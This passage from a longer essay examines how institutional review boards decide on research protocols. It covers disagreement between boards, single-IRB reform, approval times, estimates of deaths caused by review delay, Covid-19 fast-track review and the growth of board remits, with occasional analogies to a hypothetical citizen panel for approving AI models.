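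Suppose two boards receive the migraine protocol. Members of one board remember an earlier drug trial in which a patient's liver failed between monthly tests, so they ask for tests every two weeks. The other board has approved a dozen similar trials that used monthly tests without trouble, and it approves this one too. Each board is consistent with its own past, but they disagree. More training might entrench the difference if it mostly taught new members how their own board had handled such cases.

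Stark doesn't object to precedents, and she doubts that trying to remove judgement from review would improve it. Precedents cause problems when a board applies one from its own hospital to a study at thirty others, or uses an old case to judge a new method it doesn't fit. A board that has only reviewed questionnaires might treat its first study of phone location data like another questionnaire, although a week of someone's movements can reveal far more than the person meant to tell.

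Stark discusses one remedy for ill-fitting precedents, collegial review, in which people from the investigator's own research tradition assess the protocol. Some universities already let departmental subcommittees handle expedited reviews. These reviewers know what the methods involve, but personal politics can influence them more easily, so Stark suggests sending protocols to researchers at other institutions. Collegial review deals with disagreement by relying more on specialists and less on laypeople, which is roughly the opposite of what citizen sign-off would do.

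### Can two boards disagree and both be right?

Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin defended some of this variation in *Research Ethics Committees: Differences and Moral Judgement* (2004). They accepted that inconsistency is bad when it comes from carelessness, irrationality or conflicting interests. They argued that other differences are not faults, and that regulators shouldn't aim for complete agreement between committees.

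Their position is clearest when the facts are not in dispute. Suppose a study would pay healthy adults well to undergo an unpleasant and slightly dangerous procedure. Two boards know the odds of harm and understand the rules. One thinks adults may take such a risk for money if they want to, while the other thinks the offer is wrong because the payment will mostly attract people who badly need it. More data would not settle this disagreement, and requiring the boards to agree would make one board's moral view legally binding without showing that it was the better view.

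When boards disagree, a patient in one town may be able to join a trial while someone with the same illness in the next town cannot. Edwards and colleagues argued that such differences are not necessarily unjust. Their argument is fairly convincing for the migraine trial, because patients who miss it can take other drugs, but less so for a trial that offers dying patients the only treatment left to try.

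Trace and Kolstoe agree that no algorithm could do a committee's work, but they deny that this entitles committees to be inconsistent, either in what they require of researchers or in their final opinions. How far Edwards and colleagues' defence of inconsistency holds depends on how much of the variation comes from moral judgement. They have a good case where boards weigh the same risk differently, but they would agree that it doesn't cover boards that got the risk or the rule wrong.

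Much of the recorded variation looks like error. In the ventilator trial, thirteen boards approved consent forms that lacked an element listed in the regulations. A board may sometimes leave out an element in a study of minimal risk, but a trial of ventilator settings in critically ill patients probably would not qualify. In the Veterans Affairs study, one board thought the research fitted a category that needs no board review and another thought it too dangerous to allow, so at least one was wrong. About a tenth of the chairs whom Shah and colleagues surveyed counted payment to participants as a direct benefit of research, although FDA guidance treats payment as a way of recruiting people and not as a benefit to weigh against risk.

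Other cases are harder to classify. Whether prisoners should be able to join a ventilator trial is partly a moral question, since excluding them protects a group that researchers have exploited but also denies them a treatment that might help. We can't tell from the decisions alone whether the three boards that allowed prisoners and the thirteen that didn't all thought carefully about this, or whether some never considered it. A board has to give written reasons when it refuses a study but not when it approves one, so outsiders have little to examine for most decisions.

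A citizen panel would face the same difficulty, although it could rely on the moral defence more than most review boards can, since people want citizens on the panel mainly for their values. Edwards and colleagues' argument would support the panel if it refused an AI model because its members found a known risk unacceptable, but not if they had misread a test result. Without written reasons, the developer and the public could not tell which kind of refusal it was.

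### One board for each study

American regulators have responded to duplicate review by sending each study to one board. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute set up a central board for its large treatment trials. The federal institute for neurological research launched similar boards for its own networks in 2011 and 2013, according to *Ten years of Central IRB review*, an account of the stroke research network StrokeNet. In 2016 NIH announced that most multi-site studies it funds would have to use a single IRB, starting in January 2018. The revised Common Rule extended a similar requirement to federally funded research in 2020.

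NIH and HHS justified the change mainly as a way to cut duplicated work without weakening protection. It also made decisions more consistent, though that was more of a side benefit. If the migraine trial expanded to ten hospitals, one board would now decide whether prisoners could join and how often to test patients' livers, and its decisions would apply at all ten.

Each of the other nine hospitals signs a reliance agreement, a contract that hands the review to the chosen board and lists who remains responsible for what. Pearl O'Rourke, who worked on the central board for NeuroNEXT, the neurological network launched in 2011, described the board's procedure at the National Academies workshop. Two chairs check that a protocol is ready. Participating sites then raise any local concerns, which the investigator may have to resolve before the full committee votes. After approval, a site that still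 has concerns can drop out.

That network had about 25 medical centres and needed 57 reliance agreements, because many centres had their own subsites and affiliates. All the centres had agreed to accept the central board's decisions, but when the first protocol came through, some still said that it "has to have our IRB stamp on it". O'Rourke thought a single board could improve efficiency and perhaps quality, but she called a requirement to use one for all multisite research "unconscionable", given how little the government had said about the work and money involved.

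Her worry has partly come true. In March 2022, 63 people from 47 institutions, agencies and boards met by video to discuss why the requirement still caused trouble. Green, Goodman and colleagues report that most institutions that had handed over a review still required an internal submission. Some of these submissions got only a short administrative check, but others got something close to a full second review, and some staff went through every federal criterion for approval again.

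The institutions had understandable reasons, since they remain legally responsible for research on their premises and need to know whether the investigator is competent and the pharmacy can cope. Many also run other checks, such as radiation safety, through the same computer system that handles board review. But a hospital that repeats the ethics review loses most of the time the reform was meant to save. The participants also pointed out that expedited studies usually got local approval in under two weeks, so setting up a single board for them could take more effort than it saved. The participants came largely from institutions and boards that do this work, and their account is good evidence that duplication persists. It is weak evidence of how much there is, because the organisers invited them and nobody measured how common each problem was.

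A single board can also get local facts wrong. The workshop's participants warned that a distant board might approve something that state law forbids, or assume that a treatment is routine at a hospital where it isn't. The National Commission preferred local boards in 1978 because they know these facts. A single board has to ask each site for them, and the participants reported that boards often ask different questions and sites don't always supply what is needed.

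There are few results after several years. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research*, which concerns patients with brain injuries, concludes that there isn't enough data to compare central with local review on quality, satisfaction, use of resources or efficiency. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, part of a recent dispute about delay, cites a very large multisite study in which the median time from the kickoff call to central approval was 216 days. That is slow, but the figure may include time when the board had nothing to review, and it comes without a comparable figure for local boards.

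Some boards have made evaluation harder by declining to be studied. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers asked 49 single IRBs to let them observe meetings or interview staff. Twenty agreed to at least one, and the four largest commercial boards all declined. A few administrators were willing but needed permission from their companies' owners, who saw no business advantage in taking part.

The FDA has been slower to act. If a company, rather than NIH, paid for the migraine trial, the Common Rule's requirement would not apply, and each hospital could still use its own board. The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed making American institutions rely on one board for multisite research that the agency regulates, with some exceptions. Accounts from summer 2026 conflict on what became of the proposal. In July, Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026),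 a law firm's summary of a government plan to speed up trials, listed the requirement as a "potential rulemaking". In August, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *The Foundation’s Role in Advancing Medical Product Development in the United States* (2026) listed a "Single IRB Rule" under "Final Actions and Guidance Documents", with no date or details. The foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA, may have used the heading loosely, so its list is not good evidence that the rule is in force.

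The single-board requirement also does not cover sites in other countries. Thomas Coates told the National Academies workshop that an HIV prevention trial he had led at five international sites involved 14 boards in six countries. A national panel for AI models would have the same limit, since other countries could make their own decisions about a model it had approved or refused.

### Why one board can still be inconsistent

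The reform gives each study a single board, but two similar migraine trials can still go to different boards and get different answers. Green, Goodman and colleagues mention that when an investigator breaks a study's rules, the same violation can have very different consequences depending on which board is in charge, because boards disagree about what counts as serious.

Such differences are now harder to see, because when a single board reviews a protocol, there is no other decision to compare with its own. When twenty boards reviewed the same protocol, anyone could compare their decisions and notice that one had waived consent. Regulators would now have to set up such comparisons deliberately, as the Health Research Authority does in England.

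Suppose the government went further and sent every study in the country to one board. Disagreement between boards would end, but the board could still contradict its own earlier decisions. Its membership would change, and the members who stayed would forget past cases. It could approve a trial and refuse a nearly identical one two years later without anybody noticing, since no rule would make it look up the earlier case.

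Here is how the main causes of disagreement would fare under each arrangement:

| Cause | One board for each study | One board for all studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague standards | Sites in a study share one reading, but similar studies may get another | One board does all the reading, but its reading can drift |
| Different members | Sites share one group of reviewers | Members still change over the years |
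| Local conditions | The board has to learn them from each site | The same problem, for every site in the country |
| Local precedents | Boards still have separate histories | One history, if the members remember it |

According to Stark, boards that rely on memory and seldom change members tend to become rigid and look for a narrow set of problems, while boards with high turnover are likely to treat similar protocols differently over time. If a new citizen panel were drawn for each AI model, no member would remember the previous model. Two developers with similar models and similar test results could then get opposite answers a few months apart, even if both panels did their work carefully.

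To remedy this, Stark suggests a decision repository, an archive of past decisions that board members can search. Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto built one for internal use, and the University of Otago in New Zealand houses a public one. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* makes a similar proposal for research on health data and tissue, where boards must sometimes decide whether the public interest justifies using people's records without asking them. Boards would keep summaries of decided cases so that a change of members didn't substantially change the outcome. They would also check whether the old decisions were justifiable, because an archive can preserve mistakes too. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on the use of medical records in England and Wales, has adopted this model.

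The panel that investigated Tuskegee had hoped for something like this when it asked for published rulings. But researchers are often unwilling to share current protocols because they worry about intellectual property. Stark therefore thought it might make more sense to collect records from finished projects, although these go out of date sooner. AI developers would have the same reason to keep the details of a new model private, and a panel's decision on a model from two years earlier might be a poor guide to the next one.

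## How long does review take, and what does delay cost?

Regulators moved to a single board for each study mainly to save time. It is hard to tell how much time they could save, because typical figures for a full-board review at American universities range from two to twelve weeks. The figures vary partly because some boards are faster than others and partly because institutions differ in what they count as review time.

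### Approval times by route

The broadest figures come from the accrediting association AAHRPP (2022), which collected 2021 review times from the academic organisations it had accredited. At the median organisation, a full-board study took 43.5 days from submission to approval, an expedited study 22, and an exempt determination 12. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) gives the association's 2022 medians as 42, 18 and 10 days. Organisations report these times themselves, and those that seek accreditation are probably better run than average.

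Several universities publish their own, more recent figures. The most useful are UT Southwestern's *New Study Median Turnaround Time*, Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025* (2025) and Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026), which covers its medical campus.

| Institution and period | Exempt (median days) | Expedited (median days) | Full-board (median days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
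| AAHRPP, academic organisations, 2021 | 12 | 22 | 43.5 |
| UT Southwestern, lowest and highest month, December 2023 to December 2024 | 9–25 | 24–51 | 38–85 |
| Indiana University, lowest and highest quarter, July 2024 to March 2025 | 9–13 | 17–22.5 | 14–39 |
| Mount Sinai, 2025 | – | 45 | 73 |
| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 | 7 | 5 | 22 |

Median review times don't show how long the slowest reviews take. In one quarter at Indiana, half of the full-board studies got approval within 14 days, but the mean was 37, so a few must have taken much longer. Boston's full-board figure covers only nine studies, one of which took 109 days. At UT Southwestern, the typical wait was 38 days for studies approved in August 2024 and 85 days for those approved in October, so an investigator could not have planned a trial's start date around either figure.

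Comparing boards on speed is also a little unfair, because a board's times depend partly on the kind of research it receives. Nesom, Petrof and Moore asked 55 board directors 77 questions for *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*. They found that the best predictor of a board's speed and efficiency was how much biomedical research it tended to receive, especially drug research.

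Independent boards market themselves on speed. Advarra, one of the largest, advertises four to five business days for its full board to review a new multisite protocol. Approval can come later, and the company warns that follow-up questions may add time. The comparable AAHRPP figure for universities is 14 calendar days.

*Commercial vs. Internal IRBs*, by Enselman, Humfleet and Bashllari, compares the two kinds of board on trials at the University of Michigan's cancer centre. Studies sent to commercial boards spent 79 working days in start-up, against 114 for studies sent to the university's own board. The median time until a trial was ready to open fell from 240 days to 164. These times are much longer than the others given here because they cover the whole of start-up, not only the board's review. The centre didn't assign studies to boards at random, so some of the gap may come from simpler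 studies going to the commercial boards. Enselman and colleagues also note that the university's other committees kept their own oversight, so using an outside board didn't end local review.

### Where the days go

The migraine trial can show how much the measured length of a review depends on which days are counted. Suppose the investigator submits her protocol on 1 March. Before any board member sees it, the board's staff notice that a pharmacy form is missing and send it back. She returns it on 15 March. The board meets on 29 March and asks for the plainer consent form and the rule on liver tests. She rewrites both, the chair checks them, and approval arrives on 28 April.

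The review took 58 days by her own calendar, but 44 by AAHRPP's measure, which starts only when a submission is complete. The University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* reports one measure that follows AAHRPP's definition and another that adds the staff's pre-review and the time spent with other university committees. The university says the longer measure matches researchers' experience.

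The wait for a meeting is a smaller part of the total than one might expect. In AAHRPP's figures the full board first considers a study after about 14 days, so roughly two thirds of the time comes after that. The clearest breakdown by stage comes from a hospital committee in Mozambique. *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* gives these averages:

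| Stage | Average days |
| --- | --- |
| Submission to first review at a monthly meeting | 16 |
| Meeting to sending the committee's comments | 7 |
| Waiting for the investigator's reply | 36 |
| Reply to final approval | 3 |

The committee asked investigators for more information or a correction on over 90 percent of protocols, and waiting for their replies took up more than half of the review time. One investigator took 331 days to reply. Forty protocols also had to go to the national committee, and for those the average time to approval rose from 56 days to 161.

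Richer institutions divide the time more evenly. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales in 2012 spent an average of 77 days in review, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers. At Mount Sinai, the median full-board study spent 40 days with the office that runs the boards and 33 with others, such as the study team, the sponsor or another committee. Boston's investigators, by contrast, had their full-board studies back for a median of one day.

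Mount Sinai's figures also show that a board can, by itself, shorten the time a study spends in its office. Between 2024 and 2025 the office halved its median time on expedited studies, from 40 days to 20, while the time studies spent with everyone else stayed at 25 days. Full-board reviews took nine days longer over the same period, and eight of those days were added outside the office.

Investigators are not to blame for all the time a protocol spends with them. Some are slow because they are busy, and others because the board sent them four pages of questions. Patients benefit from the delay if those questions lead to an emergency number that someone answers, but not if they only lead to replacing "investigator" with "study doctor" throughout. Total time matters to patients waiting for a result, but it is a poor measure of how well the board is doing its job.

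Adding a committee tends to lengthen review, even when the committee is meant to help. Critics of the Institute of Medicine's plan for separate science committees feared this, and they seem to have been right. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* followed seven American sites that introduced or changed such committees. The boards' own median review time, excluding time when a protocol was with the investigator, rose from 24 days to 30. It should have fallen if the science committees were reducing the boards' work. About 40 percent of protocols finished review within 22 days both before and after, so the change mostly slowed studies that were already slow. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

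After a study is approved, the investigator must also wait for the board to approve any changes. At Mount Sinai, the median modification to a full-board study took 43 days. If the migraine trial's investigator wanted to add a second hospital visit halfway through, she might have to run the trial unchanged for six weeks first. Indiana's boards handled the typical amendment in two to five days, but that figure covers all amendments, including trivial ones.

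### How much of the delay is a burden?

In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) searched for every study with primary data on the time and money review takes or the limits it puts on research, and found 52. They counted a delay, expense or limit as a burden only if it added nothing to the protection of participants. Boards differed in efficiency, waiting for approval had delayed some projects, and some boards took positions that conflicted with federal guidance. Boards reviewing identical protocols sometimes asked for incompatible changes.

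Silberman and Kahn concluded that the burden was real but that the evidence was too limited to estimate its size or guide reform. They made one exception for multi-site research, where they judged that review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome (the duplication that the single IRB was supposed to end). They also noted that no national body systematically collected evidence on how review affects research.

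The review times published since then fill only part of this gap. Full-board review typically takes a month or two, but these figures don't measure how much of that time made anyone safer. To find out, someone would have to read what the board asked for and judge whether it was worth having. Investigators' opinions don't settle the question either. In Boston's survey for the first half of 2026, the review time was rated acceptable in 91 percent of responses, but the survey went only to people whose studies had reached a decision, so it would miss researchers who gave up on a project because of the wait.

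### Estimating the lives lost to delay

Critics of the boards have tried to estimate how many deaths the delay causes. The simplest method multiplies the delay by the yearly benefit of research. About 36,000 Australians were dying of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1 percent a year, or 360 lives. One cancer trial had spent two months, a sixth of a year, in ethics review, so the researchers took a sixth of 360 and concluded that about 60 patients a year died because of the delay.

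That sum credits research with the whole improvement in survival, and treats all of that research as if Australian committees had delayed it. In 2011 Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a more careful method that starts from a single trial with a known result. As Hunter sets it out, the calculation is:

*lives lost = eligible patients per month × reduction in the death rate × months of delay × increase in the share of patients who get the treatment*

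Their example was ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks in 16 countries. They filled in the formula for the United States as follows:

- **Patients.** American hospitals admitted 760,000 people with heart attacks in 1987. About 31 percent would have been eligible for the clot-dissolving treatment, which is 235,600 a year or 19,633 a month.
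- **Benefit.** The treatment cut deaths in the first five weeks by 5.6 percentage points.
- **Delay.** British hospitals recruited 177 patients a month and American hospitals only 12. If the Americans had matched the British, the trial would have filled up about eight months sooner.
- **Uptake.** Fewer than 1 percent of American cardiologists used clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks before the trial, and by 1998 about 76 percent of eligible patients got them, an increase of about 75 points.

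Multiplying these gives about 6,600 deaths. The published figure is 6,538, and the difference probably comes from rounding. The estimate leaves out patients in other countries, so in that respect it is too low.

The length of the delay is the least certain number in the calculation. ISIS-2's investigators estimated it at six months, which would give about 4,900 deaths. If American hospitals had recruited as many patients per head of population as British ones, the trial would have ended 20 months sooner, and the same formula would give about 16,500 deaths.

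A more serious difficulty is that the eight-month delay came from slow recruitment, and none of it from waiting for a board to approve the trial. Whitney and Schneider blame the slow recruitment on American consent rules. British doctors could simply mention that the patient would be in a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form in the middle of a heart attack. Hunter objects that researchers ought to get informed consent whether or not a regulator makes them, so the time it takes shouldn't be blamed on regulation. He is right about consent in general, but his argument doesn't justify a form that long. A doctor could have explained the main facts in a minute or two, and any recruitment lost because of the extra length does count against the rules. Nobody knows how much was lost, and Whitney and Schneider accept that they can't prove how far the consent rules delayed the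 trial.

The formula can also be applied to ordinary review time. Hunter uses the 77-day average from New South Wales in the ISIS-2 example and gets 2,087 deaths, though he does so to show how alarming the method's results can look before he criticises it. This calculation assumes that each day of review delays the trial's result by a day, which is often untrue. If the hospital is still negotiating a contract with the drug's maker, or the radiation safety committee has yet to meet, getting ethics approval a month earlier won't start the trial any sooner.

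ISIS-2 was also an extraordinary success, with a large benefit for a very common illness, as Whitney and Schneider acknowledge. Most trials change few deaths either way. Hunter says that delaying a trial with a negative result loses no lives, though such a trial can save many people if it shows that a popular treatment is harmful. Adding up the deaths caused by delay across all trials would be legitimate, since the unimportant trials would add almost nothing to the total. But 6,538 deaths is far too high an estimate for delaying a typical trial.

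Hunter's main objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so a delay to one study hardly reduces the total amount of research, and roughly the same number of lives get saved. This holds if the other projects are about as valuable. A cardiologist with three promising trials ready can start the second one's paperwork while a committee reads the first, but if the first matters far more than the others, whatever she does in the meantime will save fewer people. ISIS-2 was such a project, so Hunter's argument is weakest for the trials that produce the frightening estimates of deaths from delay. He accepts that some delays cause deaths without improving anybody's decision, and he wants regulators to remove them, starting with review of one study by several committees.

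Finally, the formula has no term for harm that review prevents, so it can produce a large number or zero, but never a result in favour of the boards. Whitney and Schneider said a complete analysis should also count the lives that regulation saves, and presented their method as a starting point. Some later critics dropped that caution and used the figure to support what Hunter calls "far more sweeping claims".

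The harm from delay can also be calculated only in hindsight, because the calculation depends on how well the treatment worked. When boards were reviewing ISIS-2, nobody knew its findings would save thousands of lives, and it looked much like trials that found no benefit. A citizen panel would have the same trouble with AI models, since the harm from holding one back depends on benefits that appear only after people use it.

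### Fast review during the pandemic

In early 2020, when almost any delay to Covid-19 research looked harmful, the Health Research Authority in England opened a fast track for reviewing Covid-19 studies. Its first account of the service, *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly*, covers just over 300 applications. About a tenth were studies that England's Chief Medical Officer had identified as urgent, and committees reviewed those in less than 24 hours. Another 60 percent, including work on vaccines, treatments and tests, took less than 72 hours. The rest took up to a week, with full approval soon afterwards. After about a year the service had handled about 700 studies, half of them within 36 hours, according to The BMJ's *Fast track research approval “here to stay,” says regulator*. The Health Research Authority says the average time to approval fell from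 62 days to five.

In the Health Research Authority's timeline for a standard application, the ethics committee normally reviewed it on day 18 and approval came on day 62. Calling a meeting the afternoon an application arrived would have saved at most 18 days, so most of the saving had to come from the weeks after the meeting. Researchers must therefore have been answering questions almost as soon as they received them.

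This speed depended on selecting which studies to fast-track. According to *Fast track review guidance for COVID-19 studies*, the director of the approvals service, or a delegate, decided which studies qualified. A study had to fall into a listed category and produce at least interim results within a year. Qualifying studies had dedicated staff support. The service could not keep this up for everyone, and the authority's page *COVID-19 research* records that it restricted the fast track to a limited set of studies as their number grew and vaccination progressed.

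Other countries' experience suggests that urgency alone isn't enough to make review fast. *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies*, which covers Africa, reports that the World Health Organization's committee reviewed Ebola protocols in an average of six working days. The board of the charity Médecins Sans Frontières took more than 30 days from first request to final approval, and a growing number of protocols added to its workload. Kenya's committees worked faster during Covid-19 than before but generally missed their own deadlines.

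Giving some studies priority may slow down the others. The Kyrgyz committee mentioned earlier cut its median time for expedited protocols from 15.5 working days to 9.5 during the pandemic, while its median for regular protocols rose from 9.5 to 11, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*. An increase of a day and a half at one committee could easily be chance, but some slowdown is what one would expect if the same members were reviewing both kinds of protocol.

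There is much less evidence on the quality of fast review than on its speed. A committee that approves a vaccine trial in a day may have concentrated harder, with better support and no other business, or it may have missed something, and we can't tell which from the time it took. The authority did assemble a specialist committee for at least one unusually risky study, the first trial to deliberately infect healthy volunteers with Covid-19, which it approved in February 2021. A fairer test of the fast track would be to include a fast committee in one of the authority's Shared Ethical Debate exercises, alongside ordinary committees.

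Some of the speed has lasted. After a three-month pilot, the Health Research Authority kept its fast track for trials unrelated to Covid-19, promising ethics review in half the usual time. It was persuaded by feedback from drug companies and the contractors that run their trials, who would notice a quick answer more readily than an overlooked risk. *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* gives a median of 29 days for trials that go through the Authority's combined review with the medicines regulator, with 99.8 percent finished within the 60-day target. Drug trials can therefore routinely get a full ethics review in about a month, even without an emergency.

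The fast track for ordinary trials relies on a dedicated committee of experts who regularly handle such applications. If citizens were drawn by lot for each AI model, every new group would have to learn the work while the developer waited. That wait would matter because AI developers replace their models within months.

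## Why did the boards' remit grow?

Some of the waiting comes from work that boards did not originally do. Before the 1990s, Northwestern University's board usually dealt with a social science study in about 48 hours. After the board's office expanded, even routine projects could take months, according to *Regulating Creativity* (Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues, 2007). Nothing suggests that interviewing people had become more dangerous.

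Critics use the term "mission creep" for several kinds of growth. Boards moved into new fields, such as oral history. They took on new concerns, such as protecting the university from scandal. They also began to demand more paperwork for each study. One kind can happen without the others. For example, a board that has only ever reviewed drug trials can still make its forms longer.

### How interviews came under review

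The 1966 policy that made prior review a condition of federal research grants was a response to medical experiments. Dael Wolfle, who co-wrote the recommendation behind it, later said he and his colleagues had not meant it to cover surveys and questionnaires. But James Shannon, the NIH director, thought a scientist with a needle caused less trouble than one who asked an insecure person about sex. Schrag (2009), in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, used government files to trace what followed. Officials consulted social scientists in June 1966, and some warned that committees might become either over-zealous or a rubber stamp. In December the Public Health Service extended the policy to the behavioural and social sciences anyway.

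After the Tuskegee scandal, officials at the federal health department feared that Congress would hand oversight to an independent agency, so they rushed out regulations in 1974. Charles McCarthy, who later ran the department's office for protecting research subjects, admitted that the haste had produced flawed rules. The rules did not distinguish the risks of a drug from those of a questionnaire. In 1978 the National Commission recommended a definition of human subjects that covered almost anyone a researcher talked to.

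Universities were already applying the policy broadly. In 1975 the board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology barred a researcher from interviewing Boston activists who were breaking the law to oppose school busing, because the interviews might be used against them. The risk was real, but the activists were adults who could decide for themselves whether to talk, and a journalist could have interviewed them without anyone's permission. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the same university, was so angry that he spent years campaigning against review of such work.

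Pool and his allies won a good deal in 1981, when the department exempted most interviews and surveys. Ten years later an interagency committee chaired by McCarthy took much of it back by deleting 28 words and adding two. The conditions for interviews with adults show how much a small edit can do:

| Version | When an interview study needed review |
| --- | --- |
| 1981 | Only if the records identified people, and their answers could expose them to legal liability or damage their finances or job prospects, and the questions concerned sensitive behaviour of their own, such as drug use |
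| 1991 | If the records identified people and their answers could do any of that damage or harm their reputation |
| Revised Common Rule, issued 2017 | Much as in 1991, but even these studies can be exempt if a limited review finds that the privacy protections are adequate |

Suppose a sociologist interviews nurses about how their hospital's managers treat them, and records their names. A nurse could lose her job if her answers leaked, but she isn't describing sensitive behaviour of her own, so the study would have been exempt from review under the 1981 rules. It would have needed review under the 1991 rules, which dropped the condition about sensitive behaviour. The committee that removed the condition consisted entirely of federal employees, held no hearings and gave no reason for the change.

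In 1995 the federal office went further and advised that investigators should not decide for themselves whether their studies were exempt. A researcher who thought her study was exempt now had to ask someone else at the university to confirm it. Schrag found that the office had presented no evidence that wrong exemptions were common.

In an interview about his book *Ethical Imperialism*, Schrag (2011) said he began his research expecting to find that boards started interfering with social science only in the 1990s, because of a new reading of old rules. He said this was only partly true, since officials had deliberately included social science by the late 1970s. The expansion into new fields was thus mostly a federal decision, though officials made it with little knowledge of those fields.

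### The suspensions and the compliance offices

For most of this period, many boards paid little attention to the letter of the rules. Until the late 1990s, an unpaid professor typically ran the board with one clerical assistant, the sociologist Babb writes in *Regulating Human Research*. Babb served on Boston College's board and interviewed more than 50 people who worked in or around the boards.

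Then several people were injured or died in medical studies, and the federal office gained new authority to halt research funding. It soon suspended federal funding at Duke University Medical Center, the University of Illinois at Chicago and Virginia Commonwealth University. The suspensions applied to whole institutions, so researchers could lose funding because of faults in someone else's study. Administrators at other universities worried that their funding would be suspended too.

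Northwestern is the best-documented case of how universities responded. Its office for protecting research subjects grew from two professionals to 26 staff, 21 of whom supported the boards. The number of review panels rose from one to six. The basic form for a new study grew from two pages to twelve in the social sciences and fifteen in medicine, and investigators had to attach more documents to it. Bledsoe and colleagues reconstructed much of this from memory, but most of them had served on the university's boards or worked in the office, so they knew the process as insiders as well as researchers.

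Other universities made similar but less dramatic changes. In a 2007 survey that Babb cites, more than half of respondents said their offices had at least three full-time staff. Another survey that year put the median annual cost of running a board at an academic medical centre at $781,224, most of which paid for salaries.

Some of the hiring would probably have happened without any suspensions, because research funding was also growing. NIH's budget doubled from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, and more grants mean more studies to review. But the increase in studies doesn't explain why each one needed a longer form, or why Northwestern's staff grew thirteenfold.

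Babb attributes the paperwork to the way the government audits boards. Federal auditors cannot set ethical precedents, so they mainly check procedure: whether the right people met, considered the required criteria and followed the institution's own policies. The institution must be able to prove this for every decision, and full-time staff keep such records better than professors who volunteer a few hours a month. The government had also punished universities without fully defining what it required, so universities adopted the most cautious reading of the rules, which Babb calls "hypercompliance".

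France and Britain manage their research ethics committees more directly than the United States does and give them detailed standards. Babb finds that compliance offices are generally smaller or absent where governments give clearer instructions. Stronger central control may therefore mean less paperwork, because institutions don't have to guess what the rules require.

As these offices grew, their staff also took over some decisions. Staff now decide whether a study is exempt and often tell investigators what to change before the board sees it. Experienced staff can sit on boards and approve expedited studies alone. The convened board still votes on the riskiest research, but the schoolteacher on the migraine board would never see most of the studies her university approves. A citizen panel for AI would also need an office to prepare its cases, and that office could decide many questions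 before the citizens met.

### Protecting the institution

Boards worried about more things as the paperwork grew. Bledsoe and colleagues write that university offices were originally meant to anticipate risks to subjects, but came to see their most basic task as anticipating the risk to the institution from even trivial rule violations. At Northwestern, exemptions almost disappeared for a while and nearly all social science projects went to the full board. The university was trying to pre-empt federal scrutiny, and nobody had found new dangers in these projects. The board met once a month, so a harmless study could wait months between rounds of revision.

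Universities also extended review to research that taxpayers hadn't paid for, to avoid scandals and lawsuits, according to a press release from the University of Illinois. The fear of lawsuits looks exaggerated, since Babb notes that the 1974 act gives individuals no right to sue over violations and that lawsuits involving the boards are rare. Universities had much better reason to fear losing federal money, because others had just lost theirs.

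Reviewing scientific merit is harder to classify as mission creep. The Common Rule requires boards to check that a study's design is sound, because a badly designed drug trial exposes patients to risk without producing useful knowledge. A board that asks whether 120 patients are enough for the migraine trial is doing its job. But if the same board tells a historian to write out all her questions in advance, as a survey researcher would, it imposes one field's methods on another without making anyone safer.

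### Blame for harm, but not for lost research

*Mission Creep in the IRB World* (2006), by C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues, and Carl Schneider's *The Censor's Hand* (2015) offer much the same explanation for why boards keep doing more. If a board approves a study and somebody gets hurt, there is a victim, an investigation and a signed approval. If the board stops a good study, the people who would have benefited never find out and have nobody to complain to. Schrag makes the same point about every level of the system, from federal officials down to individual boards. Gunsalus, a lawyer, chaired the University of Illinois group that popularised the complaint about mission creep. The group worked for two years and published a white paper after a conference in 2005.

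On the migraine board, a member risks nothing by proposing an extra blood test. If she doesn't propose one and a patient's liver fails, she will regret it. Her colleagues are in the same position, so the list of conditions tends to grow even if everyone on the board wants the trial to go ahead. Because a board can protect itself by adding conditions rather than refusing trials, the theory predicts long forms and repeated revisions more than refusals, which roughly matches investigators' complaints.

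Much of the support for this theory is anecdotal, but there is other evidence, including the pattern of penalties. The failings that regulators recorded in the major cases included reviewing studies at too low a level of risk, not submitting complete annual reports and approving inadequate consent forms, all of which involve too little scrutiny or documentation. When the Surgeon General extended review to social science in 1966, he promised only to "express to the grantee our concerns" if an institution blocked harmless research, a mild threat compared with the loss of federal funding.

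Northwestern's later reversal also supports the theory. By 2007 its office had reinterpreted the federal language on exemptions and moved many projects back out of full review, until only a tiny minority of social science studies still needed it. The exemptions had been available all along, so the text of the rule can't explain why the university stopped using them when it was frightened and later started again. Babb describes the same sequence nationally. In her account, local reinterpretation rather than new rules brought much of the exempt and unfunded research under review, and a movement among administrators later won some relief.

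This evidence has weaknesses. Schrag tried to improve relations between boards and oral historians before he began his archival research, and the Northwestern account covers a single university. A better test would check whether universities that regulators had punished became stricter with identical protocols than similar universities that regulators had left alone.

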